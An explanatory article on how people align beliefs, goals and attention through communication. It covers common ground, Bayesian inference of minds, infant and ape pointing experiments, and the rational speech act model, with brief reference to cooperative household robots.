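# How humans align their mental states by communicating, and artificial agents modelled on it

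## What it means to align mental states by communicating

People who do things together use speech and gesture to align what they believe, want and attend to. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), a paper on artificial assistants for kitchen and household tasks, gives an everyday example. A child is putting on shoes to go and fetch groceries when the mother comes out of the kitchen. She tells the child to take an umbrella because it is going to rain, and not to forget the avocados. She doesn't know whether the child missed the forecast or forgot the list, but her uncertainty is enough to make her speak.

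The mother's remark about the weather can change what the child believes about the afternoon. That belief, together with a wish to stay dry, gives the child a reason to take the umbrella. Her mention of the avocados changes the goal, because the errand now counts as done only if they are in the bag. The child will probably act differently, although the mother has not touched the umbrella or the shopping.

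Mental states are states of an agent that help to explain what it does, such as beliefs, goals, intentions, desires, emotions and a focus of attention. Forgács (2024), in *Meaning as mentalization*, credits the philosopher Franz Brentano with the view that such states are always *about* something. The child's belief is about the rain, for example, while a wet pavement isn't about anything. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states, and the mother uses it when she wonders what the child knows. People also attribute mental states to animals and machines. For an artificial agent, though, the words have a narrower and more exact meaning. In GOMA, the robot's belief is a set of probabilities over possible states of the room, for instance over the places where a glass might be.

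*A World Unto Itself* (Vasil, Badcock and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative communication as intentional communication that aims to align mental states. *A New Look at Infant Pointing* (Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski, 2007) shows why intention matters with an example of two people on a park bench. One leans back because she is tired, which happens to open the other's view of a tree. Both may now be looking at the tree, but nobody has communicated anything. If she instead leans back and points at it insistently, her neighbour has to work out why.

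There are not many basic reasons for doing this. The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *Communicating Without Conventions*, names three:

- Requesting: a customer points to his empty glass so that the bartender will fill it. Questions belong here too, as requests for information.
- Informing: a man in a hotel lobby drops a piece of paper without noticing, and a bystander points to it for his benefit.
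- Sharing: someone arrives at the office and says "What a beautiful day!" She wants nothing done and has no news to give. She wants company in a feeling.

The communicator wants the other person to do, know or feel something. One utterance can mix these motives, as when the mother tells her child about the rain for the child's benefit and asks for avocados for her own. The same gesture can also have different motives. Tomasello and colleagues imagine a man pointing out a bunch of keys to a woman. If both know that she has lost her keys, he is telling her where they are. If both know that he has lost his, he is asking her to fetch them. Tomasello's group holds that infants already point for all three reasons at around their first birthday. This claim rests on experiments and has its critics.

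### Three senses of alignment

"Alignment" can mean at least three things in this research, and the differences affect both the experiments and the machines.

Two people's mental states can align by matching, which means that both people are in the same state, such as believing that it will rain. In open alignment, the state is also openly shared, so each person can rely on the other having it and on being relied on in the same way. In task-relevant alignment, they agree on as much as their joint task requires and differ on everything else.

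Open alignment is the hardest kind to define. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on common ground (what people take themselves to share) gives the example of two friends, Ken and Maggy, who have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon. For this to be common ground, each must expect to meet there and also accept a statement, x, which says that they both believe they expect to meet there and that x itself is true. The statement refers to itself so that it can replace an endless list of beliefs (Ken believes that Maggy believes that Ken believes, and so on) that no one could hold in mind.

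Two people can have the same belief without either knowing that the other has it, and this hard case distinguishes the senses of alignment. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) presents the case as a cartoon. Two security guards, Sally and Edward, stand in different aisles of a library that bans food and drink. Each sees a student spill coffee, but neither guard can see the other.

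The guards' beliefs about the spill match perfectly, but there is no open alignment between them. Whether they have task-relevant alignment depends on the task. If someone has to report the spill and a second report does no harm, matching beliefs are enough, since each guard will report it. But if exactly one guard should go while the other stays at the post, each needs to know what the other has seen. Otherwise they might both go to report the spill and leave the library empty.

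Ordinary people draw the distinction too, if imperfectly. De Freitas and colleagues showed 57 participants the cartoon, along with a version in which the guards stood in plain view of each other, and asked whether Edward had reason to hold a belief nested eighteen layers deep, of the form "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes..." When the guards were in plain view, 89.5% agreed that he did, compared with 17.5% when they were hidden. Perfect reasoners would have given 100% and 0%, so roughly one participant in six saw openness where there was none. The sample is small and the judgements are about cartoon characters, but the gap is very large.

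In another version of the cartoon, Sally peeks through a gap in the shelves and sees Edward looking at the spill. Later Edward, unknown to her, peeks through a different gap and sees her looking at it. Each now knows that the other knows. Tomasello and colleagues, who explicitly set the philosophical literature aside, define "knowing together" as both people knowing that they both know. Taken literally, this common shorthand covers the two guards. But neither guard knows that the other has seen them looking, so neither can assume that the other is counting on them. Adding another level or two of knowledge wouldn't fix the definition. De Freitas and colleagues note that no finite number of levels of beliefs about beliefs logically adds up to common knowledge, the philosophers' term for knowledge that is out in the open between people. An event that both people witness in plain view of each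 other does justify inferring common knowledge.

The difference also changes what people are willing to risk. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked participants whether to make hot dog buns, a gamble that depended on a butcher making the hot dogs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, only about 10% took the gamble when they learned the day's price privately, just under half did when a messenger also gave them some idea of who else knew it, and more still did when a loudspeaker announced it to everyone.

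This is why it can be worth telling people what they already know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that their instructor, Peter, will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." The students learn nothing new about Peter, but they can now plan around his lateness together. The mother at the door may be doing the same. If the child had already heard the forecast, her reminder adds nothing about the weather, but she can stop wondering whether the child knows.

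Matching without openness is also a poor basis for understanding a signal. Tomasello and colleagues imagine that you have been thinking about special tyres for your bicycle and have told no one. If a friend then points to a bicycle with exactly those tyres, you will probably conclude that he means something else, because he can't know you have been thinking about them. Sometimes people prefer to avoid openness. A guest who thinks it rude to ask for more wine may leave his empty glass where the host will notice it, hoping the host won't realise that this was deliberate.

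Task-relevant alignment limits how much two agents need to agree on. Ying and colleagues point out that a belief can be about any part of the world, so it is extremely difficult to make two agents agree on everything. Their robot therefore looks for differences in belief that would change somebody's plan. If the user will never need the glass, the user and the robot can disagree about where it is. Partners in a joint activity may even need to differ, since each has a different role and perspective.

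"Task-relevant" limits how much has to be aligned, while "matching" and "open" describe how. One job can call for both matching and open alignment. Two cooks may need only matching beliefs about which pot is hot, but an open agreement about who lifts it. The sharing motive fits the task-relevant sense badly, because a remark like "What a beautiful day!" serves no task. This may be why the GOMA assistant requests and informs but does not share.

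### The difference from value alignment

In AI research, "alignment" usually means value alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what people want, or what they ought to want. It concerns the system's goals, and only the system adjusts. Mental-state alignment also covers beliefs, attention and feelings, and either side may adjust. For example, the child can answer that the forecast has changed, and the mother then updates her belief.

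Aligned mental states and good values can each exist without the other. Two burglars who have openly agreed on the house, the hour and the lookout have well-aligned mental states but bad values. Conversely, a robot may have the right goal because it wants only what its user wants, a glass of water. But if the user thinks the glass is in the fridge and the robot knows it is in the cabinet, their beliefs conflict until one of them speaks.

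Both kinds of alignment are involved when a machine has to find out a person's goal. In one of the two set-ups that Ying and colleagues consider, the robot isn't told the human's goal and has to infer it. A separate step in the program then makes that goal the robot's own. Without that step, the robot would understand the human but have no reason to help.

### Inferring a mind from an action

The robot's inference, like the mother's guess about her child, runs backwards. Planning goes from a mind to an action: given what I believe and want, what should I do? Inverse planning starts from the action and looks for the beliefs and goals that would have made it sensible. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, developed a computational account of human theory of mind from this family of ideas. The core of it is Bayes' rule:

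P(mind | action) ∝ P(action | mind) × P(mind)

The term on the left is the probability that someone has particular beliefs and goals, given what they have just done. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, P(action | mind) is how likely a person with those beliefs and goals would be to act that way, and P(mind) is how likely that state of mind seemed before the action. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate mind and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

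Suppose the mother sees the child walk past the umbrella stand. At first she thinks the child is equally likely to expect rain or a dry day. She estimates that a child who expects rain would leave the umbrella behind one time in ten, and a child who expects a dry day nine times in ten. (The numbers are invented.) Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of leaving the umbrella gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for rain and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for dry. Scaled to add up to 1, these give a 90% chance that the child doesn't know about the rain, so she should speak up.

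Now suppose they had watched the forecast together, so she begins 95% sure the child expects rain. The products become 0.095 and 0.045, and the chance that the child is unaware falls to about 32%. When the child walks past the umbrella stand, she now thinks it more likely that the child forgot the umbrella. Perhaps the child doesn't mind getting wet, but she can't infer this because an observer of this kind considers only the possibilities it starts with, and her two left out the child's desires.

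Speech fits the same scheme because an utterance is also an action. To update its estimate of the human's goal, the GOMA robot multiplies it by two likelihoods, one for what the person did and one for what the person said. Some designers leave out speech. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built agents that infer their partners' beliefs from behaviour alone. These agents collided less and duplicated less work than agents with no theory of mind. Behaviour can be enough when the partner is in view and the task is narrow. Collins, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, add that human collaborators can also tell each other things, and that existing models struggle in open-ended settings.

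### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that understanding a speaker means recognising an intention, and later that conversation rests on cooperation. The psychologist Herbert Clark treated conversation as a joint activity built on common ground. Tomasello drew on both and looked for the same structure in the gestures of infants who cannot yet talk and of apes. Forgács notes, however, that relevance theory, which also grew out of Grice's work, drops the assumption of cooperation, and that theorists still dispute whether communication requires people to attribute mental states.

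Builders of artificial agents had a practical reason to take up the idea. Ying and colleagues write that earlier work on joint planning typically assumed that both agents could see everything and knew the task. A real robot sees only part of its surroundings and often doesn't know what its user wants. Its instructions are also ambiguous, because people rely on context to fill in what they leave unsaid. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) addresses this ambiguity with simulated agents that treat each signal as a cooperative partner's attempt to coordinate perspectives. These agents outperformed the comparison systems even when they reasoned about each other at only the shallowest level.

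## What infants' pointing shows about communicating to share and inform

Infants start pointing for other people at about 11 or 12 months, when most can say very little, so pointing is a good place to look for the beginnings of cooperative communication. If one-year-olds point to change what an adult knows or feels, then people try to influence each other's mental states before they can talk, and language builds on that skill. If they point only because it gets results, the skill must come later and may depend on words.

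Researchers call these the rich and lean interpretations. On a lean interpretation, the infant wants the adult to do something, such as fetch a toy or smile, and has learned that pointing achieves this. The infant needn't suppose that the adult knows or feels anything. Tomasello and colleagues argued for a rich interpretation in 2007. They broke adult pointing down into its parts and looked for each one in infants.

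### The case for a rich interpretation

As with the lost keys and the bicycle tyres, a point means little unless the two people share some context and the one who sees it can work out the other's motive. An infant who points as adults do must therefore be able to use common ground and direct someone's attention to a particular thing, and must have a motive that concerns the other person.

Infants use common ground when they interpret other people's pointing. In one experiment that Tomasello and colleagues review, an adult hid a toy in one of two buckets as a game and then pointed to the bucket that held it. Infants of 14 months found the toy, but they failed when the adult extended her finger toward the bucket in the same way while absorbed in examining her wrist.

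In another experiment, 18-month-olds were tidying up with an adult. When she pointed to a toy, they put it in the basket. If they had been stacking rings on a post with her instead, they stacked the toy when she pointed to it. If a second adult, who had not helped to tidy up, came in and pointed to the toy, they did not put it away. The gesture was the same each time, so the infants must have been doing more than following a finger.

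Infants also seem to have particular things in mind when they point, including things that are no longer there. The developmental psychologist Ulf Liszkowski and his colleagues showed 12-month-olds something interesting, which then disappeared. Most infants pointed to the place where it had been, especially if the adult had not seen it. An infant who only wanted the adult to turn towards a visible object would have had no reason to point there.

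Pointing at 12 months is better evidence that infants try to make mental states match than that they try to bring them into the open. Tomasello and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether one-year-olds, like adults, want the other person to know that they are pointing something out on purpose. Infants do make eye contact and check that they have the adult's attention, which may be a simple form of wanting this. The best evidence comes from much older children. In one study, an adult misunderstood what 30-month-olds were asking for but happened to give them the right thing. The children still corrected her, so they wanted her to understand them as well as to hand over the object.

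Babies of three months already make the pointing hand shape, with the index finger extended, and already want things from adults. But they don't point for anyone until about 12 months, around the time they begin to understand other people's goals and attention and to remember what they have experienced together. Tomasello and colleagues take this timing as further evidence that pointing depends on this understanding. It is only weak support, because a great deal else changes in a baby's first year.

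### Pointing to share

Moore and colleagues, the main defenders of a lean interpretation at the time, had noticed that infants sometimes point to things the adult is already looking at. Pointing can't redirect the adult's attention in such cases, so they concluded that the infant wants a warm reaction to herself and that the object hardly matters.

Liszkowski and colleagues tested this in 2004. They got 12-month-olds to point by making puppets and other interesting things appear at a distance. The adult then responded to the infant's points in one of four ways:

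- She showed delight at the infant and never looked at the puppet.
- She looked at the puppet and ignored the infant.
- She did nothing.
- She looked back and forth between the puppet and the infant, showing pleasure.

Only the last response satisfied the infants, though the first should have done so if Moore and colleagues were right. When the adult responded in the last way, the infants typically pointed once, at length. With the other three responses, they repeated the gesture, as if trying again, and pointed less and less for that adult over the session.

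In a later version, the adult looked with interest at the wrong object, and the infants pointed again at the right one. When the adult found the right object but just said a bored "Uh...", the infants did not repeat the point, though they pointed less for that adult on later trials. So infants seem to distinguish an adult who has misunderstood them from one who has understood but doesn't share their enthusiasm, which is hard to explain if they only want attention.

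Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra (2007) suggested that infants may instead point to get information. Infants live among people who know far more than they do, and pointing lets them ask about something before they have the words. This interpretation assumes little generosity on the infant's part, but it does assume some understanding of minds, since asking makes sense only if the adult might know the answer.

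The experiments on sharing don't exclude the possibility that infants point to get information. An adult who looks at the puppet and then smiles at the infant conveys something about the puppet, for instance that it is nothing to be afraid of. An adult who only smiles at the infant, or only stares at the puppet, conveys much less. And an adult who says "Uh..." may not be worth asking again. Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai (2026), in *Growing Communicators*, describe an experiment that supports this interpretation more directly. In it, 16-month-olds were more inclined to point to new objects for an adult who had given them reliable information than for one who had not. A wish to share excitement doesn't obviously explain that preference.

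### Pointing to inform

In 2006, Liszkowski and colleagues separated asking from telling by giving infants knowledge that an adult lacked. Infants of 12 months watched an adult misplace or lose track of an object and then start searching for it. They pointed to that object more often than to another that had gone missing in the same way but that the adult did not need. They didn't whine or reach for it, so they probably didn't want it for themselves. They also showed no excitement about it.

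These results count against several of the rival interpretations. The infants had nothing to ask, because they already knew where the object was. If they had wanted only a reaction, pointing to the other object should have worked just as well. Tomasello and colleagues report the direction of the results but not the size of the groups or the differences, so their review gives little indication of how strong the effects were.

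Meng and Hashiya (2014), in *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States*, further object that infants may simply have learned to respond to signs that an adult is searching, such as frowning, lifting her hands and asking where the thing has gone. A follow-up by Liszkowski's group partly answers this. The adult again searched, but she had put one of two objects aside herself and had not noticed the other fall. Infants pointed more often to the one that had fallen. The adult's searching can explain why they pointed, but it can't by itself explain why they pointed more often to that object.

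Meng and Hashiya tested infants with an adult who wasn't searching for anything. Sixteen infants aged 13 to 18 months played with one toy with an experimenter, and with another toy with their mother while the experimenter was out of the room. Both toys then appeared in windows behind the experimenter, who chatted to the infant and asked nothing. On average, infants pointed first to the toy that was new to the experimenter on 66% of the trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. They had looked at the two toys for almost exactly the same time beforehand. Repeated pointing and reaching, the usual signs of a request, were rare. In a second experiment the experimenter had never seen either toy, and the preference disappeared.

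An adult who has never seen a toy is a poor source of information about it, so this result is also evidence against the information-seeking interpretation. The one remaining lean alternative is that an infant who enjoys lively reactions might expect a livelier one from somebody seeing a toy for the first time.

Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024), in *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, set a stricter test. They argue that persistence alone proves little, because pet dogs and great apes also repeat their signals until a person does what they want, without necessarily thinking about what the person knows. Better evidence would be an infant who changes the form of the gesture when the partner needs more information, before anything has gone wrong and even though this takes more effort.

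In their first experiment, 24 infants aged 18 months sat opposite an experimenter with two objects between them. One was a toy that set off music and lights, and the other did nothing. The experimenter asked "Where is it? Show it to me!" When the toy was behind the other object, an ordinary point would have seemed to indicate the wrong one. Infants avoided this by raising the arm to point over the nearer object or by pointing from the side. They did so in 68% of cases, compared with 9% when the toy was in front. They did so in only 24% of cases when the toy was in the far position with nothing in front of it, so distance alone does not explain the difference.

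Two further experiments, with 48 infants each, varied what the partner knew. The objects were now under identical cups. In the second experiment, the person who came back was either the one who had hidden the objects or a colleague who had not seen them being hidden. In the third, the same person always came back, but she had either watched somebody swap the objects or missed the swap.

| What the partner had seen | Points at the wanted toy | Modified points, toy behind | Modified points, toy in front |
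|---|---|---|---|
| The hiding | 47.9% | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Not the hiding | 69.8% | 37.0% | 12.5% |
| The swap | 51.3% | 19.6% | 17.7% |
| Not the swap | 75.0% | 54.3% | 12.5% |

Infants pointed to the right place more often for a partner who lacked the information, and they adapted the gesture for her mainly when the toy was behind. Persistence doesn't explain this pattern, and neither does a wish for attention, because the partner was attentive in every condition. The third experiment also addresses a weakness of the second, in which infants might have reacted to a new face.

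One reason for caution is that Tauzin and colleagues excluded 61 of the 181 infants they tested, nearly all because they pointed too rarely. Another is that with an informed partner, infants picked out the toy they wanted only about half the time, as they would have by pointing at random. They may have seen no need to be careful with someone who already knew, but that is a guess. More importantly, these infants wanted the toy, so the experiments show that infants keep track of what a partner has seen when they make a request. Whether infants also inform people for those people's own good, which Liszkowski and colleagues set out to show in 2006, is a separate question that these experiments don't answer.

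### What toddlers do at home

Experimenters set up situations in which the child knows something the adult doesn't. Karadağ and colleagues looked at how often toddlers inform others without such a setup. They used hour-long home videos of 47 toddlers in New York, aged 13, 18 or 23 months, and coded the 2,817 occasions on which a toddler started an interaction by pointing, reaching, giving an object or holding one out. The coders judged that 49.9% were expressive, meaning that the toddler wanted to share interest, attention or a feeling. Another 40% were requests for an object or an action, 8.3% were attempts to get information or help, and only 1.7% gave information.

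That amounts to 47 occasions of informing in the whole sample, and 29 of the 47 toddlers never informed anyone unprompted. At 13 months, the average was about one occasion every two and a half hours. But if one also counts answers to questions that the parent really needed answered, such as where an object was when the parent couldn't see it, 40 of the 47 toddlers informed somebody at least once.

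The low figure is compatible with the experiments, because a toddler at home seldom knows something useful that the parent doesn't. But sharing and requesting make up nearly all of toddlers' uses of these gestures, and asking is about five times as common as telling. The proportion for sharing is probably somewhat too high, since the coders chose "expressive" whenever the context was unclear. The videos can't be used to decide between rich and lean interpretations, because the coders had to interpret the intention behind each gesture to classify it. Karadağ and colleagues doubt that toddlers need a theory of mind to pass on information. They also cite research suggesting that 18-month-olds often help because they want to join in or see an action completed, and not only because the other person needs something.

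The link between pointing and looking at other people may also change with age. In *When do toddlers point during mealtime?*, Kasuya and Nonaka (2023) filmed six toddlers at lunch in a Japanese daycare centre. At 13 months, how much toddlers pointed during a meal was barely correlated with how much they looked at the caregiver's face (0.13), but by 17 months the correlation had risen to 0.66. The sample is very small, but the result fits the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy's view that awareness of other people's attention grows gradually out of months of face-to-face play, rather than from a sudden discovery of minds around the first birthday. The strictest pointing experiments, by Tauzin and colleagues, tested 18-month-olds, so their findings may not hold at 12 months.

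### Whether infants represent beliefs

Informing someone requires some grasp of what she doesn't know, but not the further idea that she may believe something false. Psychologists have traditionally tested whether children understand false beliefs with a story in which somebody puts an object in one place and it is moved while she is away. From about the age of four, children can usually say where she will look for it. Around 2005, experiments began to suggest that infants in their second year also expect people to act on false beliefs. The evidence came largely from where infants looked and for how long.

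Cheung, Xiao and Lai (2012), in *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication*, applied this kind of method to communication. Infants watched one woman speak, after which a second woman took hold of one of two toys. When the speaker later sat alone and took hold of a toy, the 12-month-olds looked longer if she chose the other one, as though they had expected her to want the toy the second woman had taken. They did the same if she had clapped instead of speaking, but not if she had read aloud from a book or kept silent. The researchers conclude that infants expect communication to pass on an intention. The final sample was 70 infants in four groups, after the loss of another 47, and the conclusion depends on interpreting longer looks as surprise.

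False-belief findings based on looking behaviour have since proved hard to replicate. The doctoral thesis *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes a survey of 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes. An influential 2007 study did not replicate even though some of its original authors took part in the attempt.

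There are several explanations for the mixed record. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that children could pass some of the infant tasks by tracking only who knows something and who doesn't. Tomasello (2018), in *How children come to understand false beliefs*, argues that his theory of shared intentionality explains why infants and apes pass some versions while only older children pass others. In the theory, as described in the critical review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, infants and apes follow what an individual has in mind, using abilities that evolved for competition. To pass the classic task, a child must also coordinate her own perspective with a conflicting one and compare both with what is objectively true, which she learns to do only through years of sharing attention and talk. Under the theory, three-year-olds also do worse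 than infants for a time, but the review treats this dip as unproven.

In *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022) take a middle position. They propose that belief understanding starts in live interaction, when a toddler responds directly to someone who is acting on wrong information, and becomes theoretical later. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers still think theory of mind develops late, in the preschool years.

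ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of many laboratories that includes defenders and critics of the early findings, tried to establish which results replicate. The group began with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

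Participants watched a cartoon chase through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of the two lower exits. The character being chased hid in one box and then moved to the other. The chaser either watched all of this or was away during the move. Then the chaser entered the tunnel, and while it was out of sight, the researchers recorded which exit the participants looked at. Participants who keep track of what the chaser knows should expect an informed chaser to come out at the exit by the box where the character is hiding, and should have less reason to expect this of an ignorant one.

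Adults looked as predicted, but Zimmer reports that toddlers looked towards the right exit in both conditions, and more strongly when the chaser was ignorant. The toddlers could anticipate where a chaser was heading in simpler trials, so a general failure to look ahead does not explain the result. Zimmer thinks it plausible that the cartoons were at fault, for example because their timing differed between the two conditions or because they demanded too much memory and attention.

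This matters more for pointing than a failure with false beliefs would, because the rich interpretation requires infants to understand knowledge and ignorance but not false beliefs. Tauzin and colleagues appear to have found that 18-month-olds distinguish knowledge from ignorance, whereas ManyBabies 2, a much larger study, did not find this in children of that age and older. But in Tauzin and colleagues' task, the child had a partner who asked a question and could hand over a toy, while in ManyBabies 2 the child watched two strangers in a cartoon. If Moll and colleagues are right, children should succeed at the first task and have difficulty with the second. That is a reasonable way to reconcile the results, but nobody has yet repeated the pointing experiments on nearly as large a scale as ManyBabies 2.

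### What apes do with pointing

Tomasello and colleagues hold that infants point as they do because of a readiness to share and help that is specific to humans. That explanation would fail if apes pointed in the same way.

Wild apes don't point for one another, apart from one possible sighting. About 60 to 70% of captive chimpanzees, without training, point to food they can't reach so that a human will fetch it. They keep pointing to the best food on offer even after receiving something worse. Some apes raised by humans have shown a newcomer where somebody hid food many hours earlier. Apes have also pointed to where a tool was hidden when a human needed it to get them food. But by Tomasello and colleagues' account, these are all requests, and apes don't point to share an interest or to give others information those others need.

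Apes also have trouble when a human points to help them. In an object-choice task, an experimenter hides food in one of several containers and points to the right one. Apes generally follow the gesture to the container but don't conclude that the food is inside. The same chimpanzees succeed if the experimenter strains to reach the container as though she wanted the food for herself. They apparently understand a competitor's goal but don't expect anyone to point for their benefit. Infants succeed at the pointing version of the task at 14 months.

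Dogs also do reasonably well at this task, which complicates the comparison. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that dogs may take a point as an order to go somewhere. If obeying such an order is enough to find the food, infants' success in this task doesn't prove that they take the point as information. The tidying-up experiment is better evidence, because infants responded differently to the same gesture depending on what they had been doing with the person who made it.

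Tauzin and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment that used a version of their pointing task with apes. The apes adapted their gestures when the food they wanted lay behind something less attractive, though perhaps only because the food was farther away. They did not adapt their gestures more for a human who had missed the hiding than for one who had seen it. Tauzin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that only humans adjust their communication to what a partner knows.

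Within months, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) reported contrary evidence in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*. A bonobo watched somebody hide a treat, such as a grape, under one of several cups. A human partner either saw this or did not. The partner then asked where the food was and waited ten seconds (Smithsonian Magazine, *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*). If the partner had seen the hiding, the bonobo generally waited for the food. If not, the bonobo quickly pointed to the right cup.

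According to a news report on Slashdot, over 24 trials in each condition, the bonobos pointed on about 20% more trials for the ignorant partner and were 1.5 seconds faster. The researchers had registered the study in advance, according to the abstract that Bownds (2025) reprints on his blog. Because the partner paused for ten seconds in both conditions, the difference can't come from the apes repeating a signal that had failed.

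The study tested three bonobos, and Catherine Crockford, a primate researcher who was not involved, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect. This is enough to show that some bonobos have the ability, but it gives little idea of how common it is. These apes may also have learned a simple rule from long experience with people, such as pointing whenever the human was not watching. Krupenye interprets the result more strongly, telling Scientific American that the bonobos "knew when their partner was ignorant".

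Like the bonobos, the toddlers in Tauzin and colleagues' experiments wanted something for themselves, depended on a partner to get it, and pointed more when the partner had missed a crucial event. Whether the proposed explanation is a learned rule or an ability to track what the partner knows, it should be considered for both groups. The claim that only humans adjust their pointing to a partner's ignorance is therefore now hard to defend in its general form.

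A narrower claim survives, because the toddlers also changed the shape of their gesture to suit what the partner knew, and apes did not do this in the 2020 experiment. Tauzin argues in a published reply, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, that taking a partner's knowledge into account can play a central role in human interactions but not in those of apes. The bonobo result also does not show that apes have the motives that Tomasello and colleagues consider most distinctive of humans. The bonobos informed their partner, but they did so to get a grape. The experiment did not test sharing for its own sake, which accounts for about half of what toddlers do with their gestures at home. A direct test of the informing motive would be to hide something that only the human wants and see whether the bonobo still points.

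## How listeners infer meaning by assuming a cooperative speaker

When a customer at a bar points to his empty glass, the bartender refills it. When somebody doing the dishes points to an empty glass, the person next to her passes it. Both people point to an empty glass, so the difference in meaning must come from something other than the object. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) separates two difficulties in interpreting pointing. Pointing is overloaded, because one gesture can refer to many things. Wittgenstein illustrated this by asking his readers to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour. Pointing is also indirect, because you can know what somebody is pointing to without knowing what to do about it.

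People overcome both difficulties by pragmatic inference. They use the context, and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, to work out what she means beyond the literal signal. Grice called this assumption the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in four maxims, which Forgács lists as quality, quantity, relevance and manner. Roughly, speakers should say what they have reason to believe, say as much as is needed and no more, keep to the point, and be clear and brief. A speaker can also imply something by breaking a maxim on purpose. For example, a dinner guest who answers a question about the food by praising the plates implies that she didn't like the food.

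Relevance theory drops the assumption of cooperation and keeps only Grice's maxim of relevance. It treats relevance as a general tendency of the mind to look for the largest effect for the least effort. Neither Grice's theory nor relevance theory quantifies how much more likely one interpretation is than another, so both are hard to test precisely or build into a machine.

### The rational speech act model

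Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, modelled this inference quantitatively with what is now known as the rational speech act (RSA) model. It has three layers. A literal listener knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses her words by considering how the literal listener would interpret them. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer what such a speaker probably had in mind, which is inverse planning applied to speech.

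Suppose three cards lie face up on a table: the four of clubs, the six of clubs and the four of spades. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word, either "clubs", "spades", "four" or "six". The listener at first thinks all three cards equally likely. The speaker then says "clubs".

The literal listener divides his belief equally among the cards that fit the word. "Clubs" and "four" each fit two cards, so either word gives each matching card a probability of 1/2. "Six" and "spades" each fit only one card, which gets a probability of 1.

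The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right card. In the form of the model that Bohn, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Individual Differences in Children's Information Integration During Pragmatic Word Learning*, use, she chooses each word in proportion to the literal listener's probability of success, raised to a power α:

P(word | card) ∝ P(literal listener picks card | word)^α

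If she means the four of clubs, "clubs" and "four" each succeed half the time, so she says each with probability 0.5 at any power. If she means the six of clubs, "clubs" succeeds half the time and "six" always does. At power 1, she says "clubs" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33. At power 4, the 0.5 becomes 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and the probability falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 1) = 0.059.

The pragmatic listener multiplies these probabilities by his starting beliefs and scales the results to add up to 1. His starting beliefs are equal, so they cancel out. He gives the four of clubs a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.60 at power 1 and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.059) = 0.89 at power 4.

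| Card | Speaker says "clubs", power 1 | Listener's belief, power 1 | Speaker says "clubs", power 4 | Listener's belief, power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of clubs | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Six of clubs | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.059 | 0.11 |
| Four of spades | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The listener thinks that if the speaker had meant the six, she would probably have said "six". The higher the power, the more strongly he expects her to pick the most helpful word. At power 0, he expects her to pick any true word at random, so the two clubs are equally likely to him.

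Common ground affects the starting beliefs. If the two of them had just been talking about the six, so that it began three times as likely as the four of clubs, then at power 1 the six would have a probability of 0.67 and the four 0.33.

### Do people reason like this?

Frank and Goodman tested the model on adults recruited online. Each participant saw three objects, for example a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, which have the same structure as the three cards. One group of 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another group of 263 read a single word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group guessed the object after hearing an unknown word. The researchers used these guesses to measure how eye-catching each object was, which gave them the model's starting beliefs.

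The bets closely matched the model's predictions, with a correlation of 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some of those predictions are trivial, because a word that fits only one object leaves nothing to infer. When Frank and Goodman excluded every case in which the model predicted 0 or 100%, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, think that these figures make the model look better than it is. Only about 17% of the original trials had the structure of the card example, in which pragmatic reasoning can single out one object. In about a third of the trials, the word alone identified the object, and in about another 40%, no reasoning could have identified it. No one had compared RSA with a simpler model of a listener who relies only on what the word means and which object stands out.

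Sikos and colleagues made that comparison in a much larger experiment, with 1,098 people as listeners. The RSA model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.87, and those of the simpler literal-listener model at 0.89. Without the trivial cases, the correlations were 0.52 for RSA and 0.61 for the literal-listener model.

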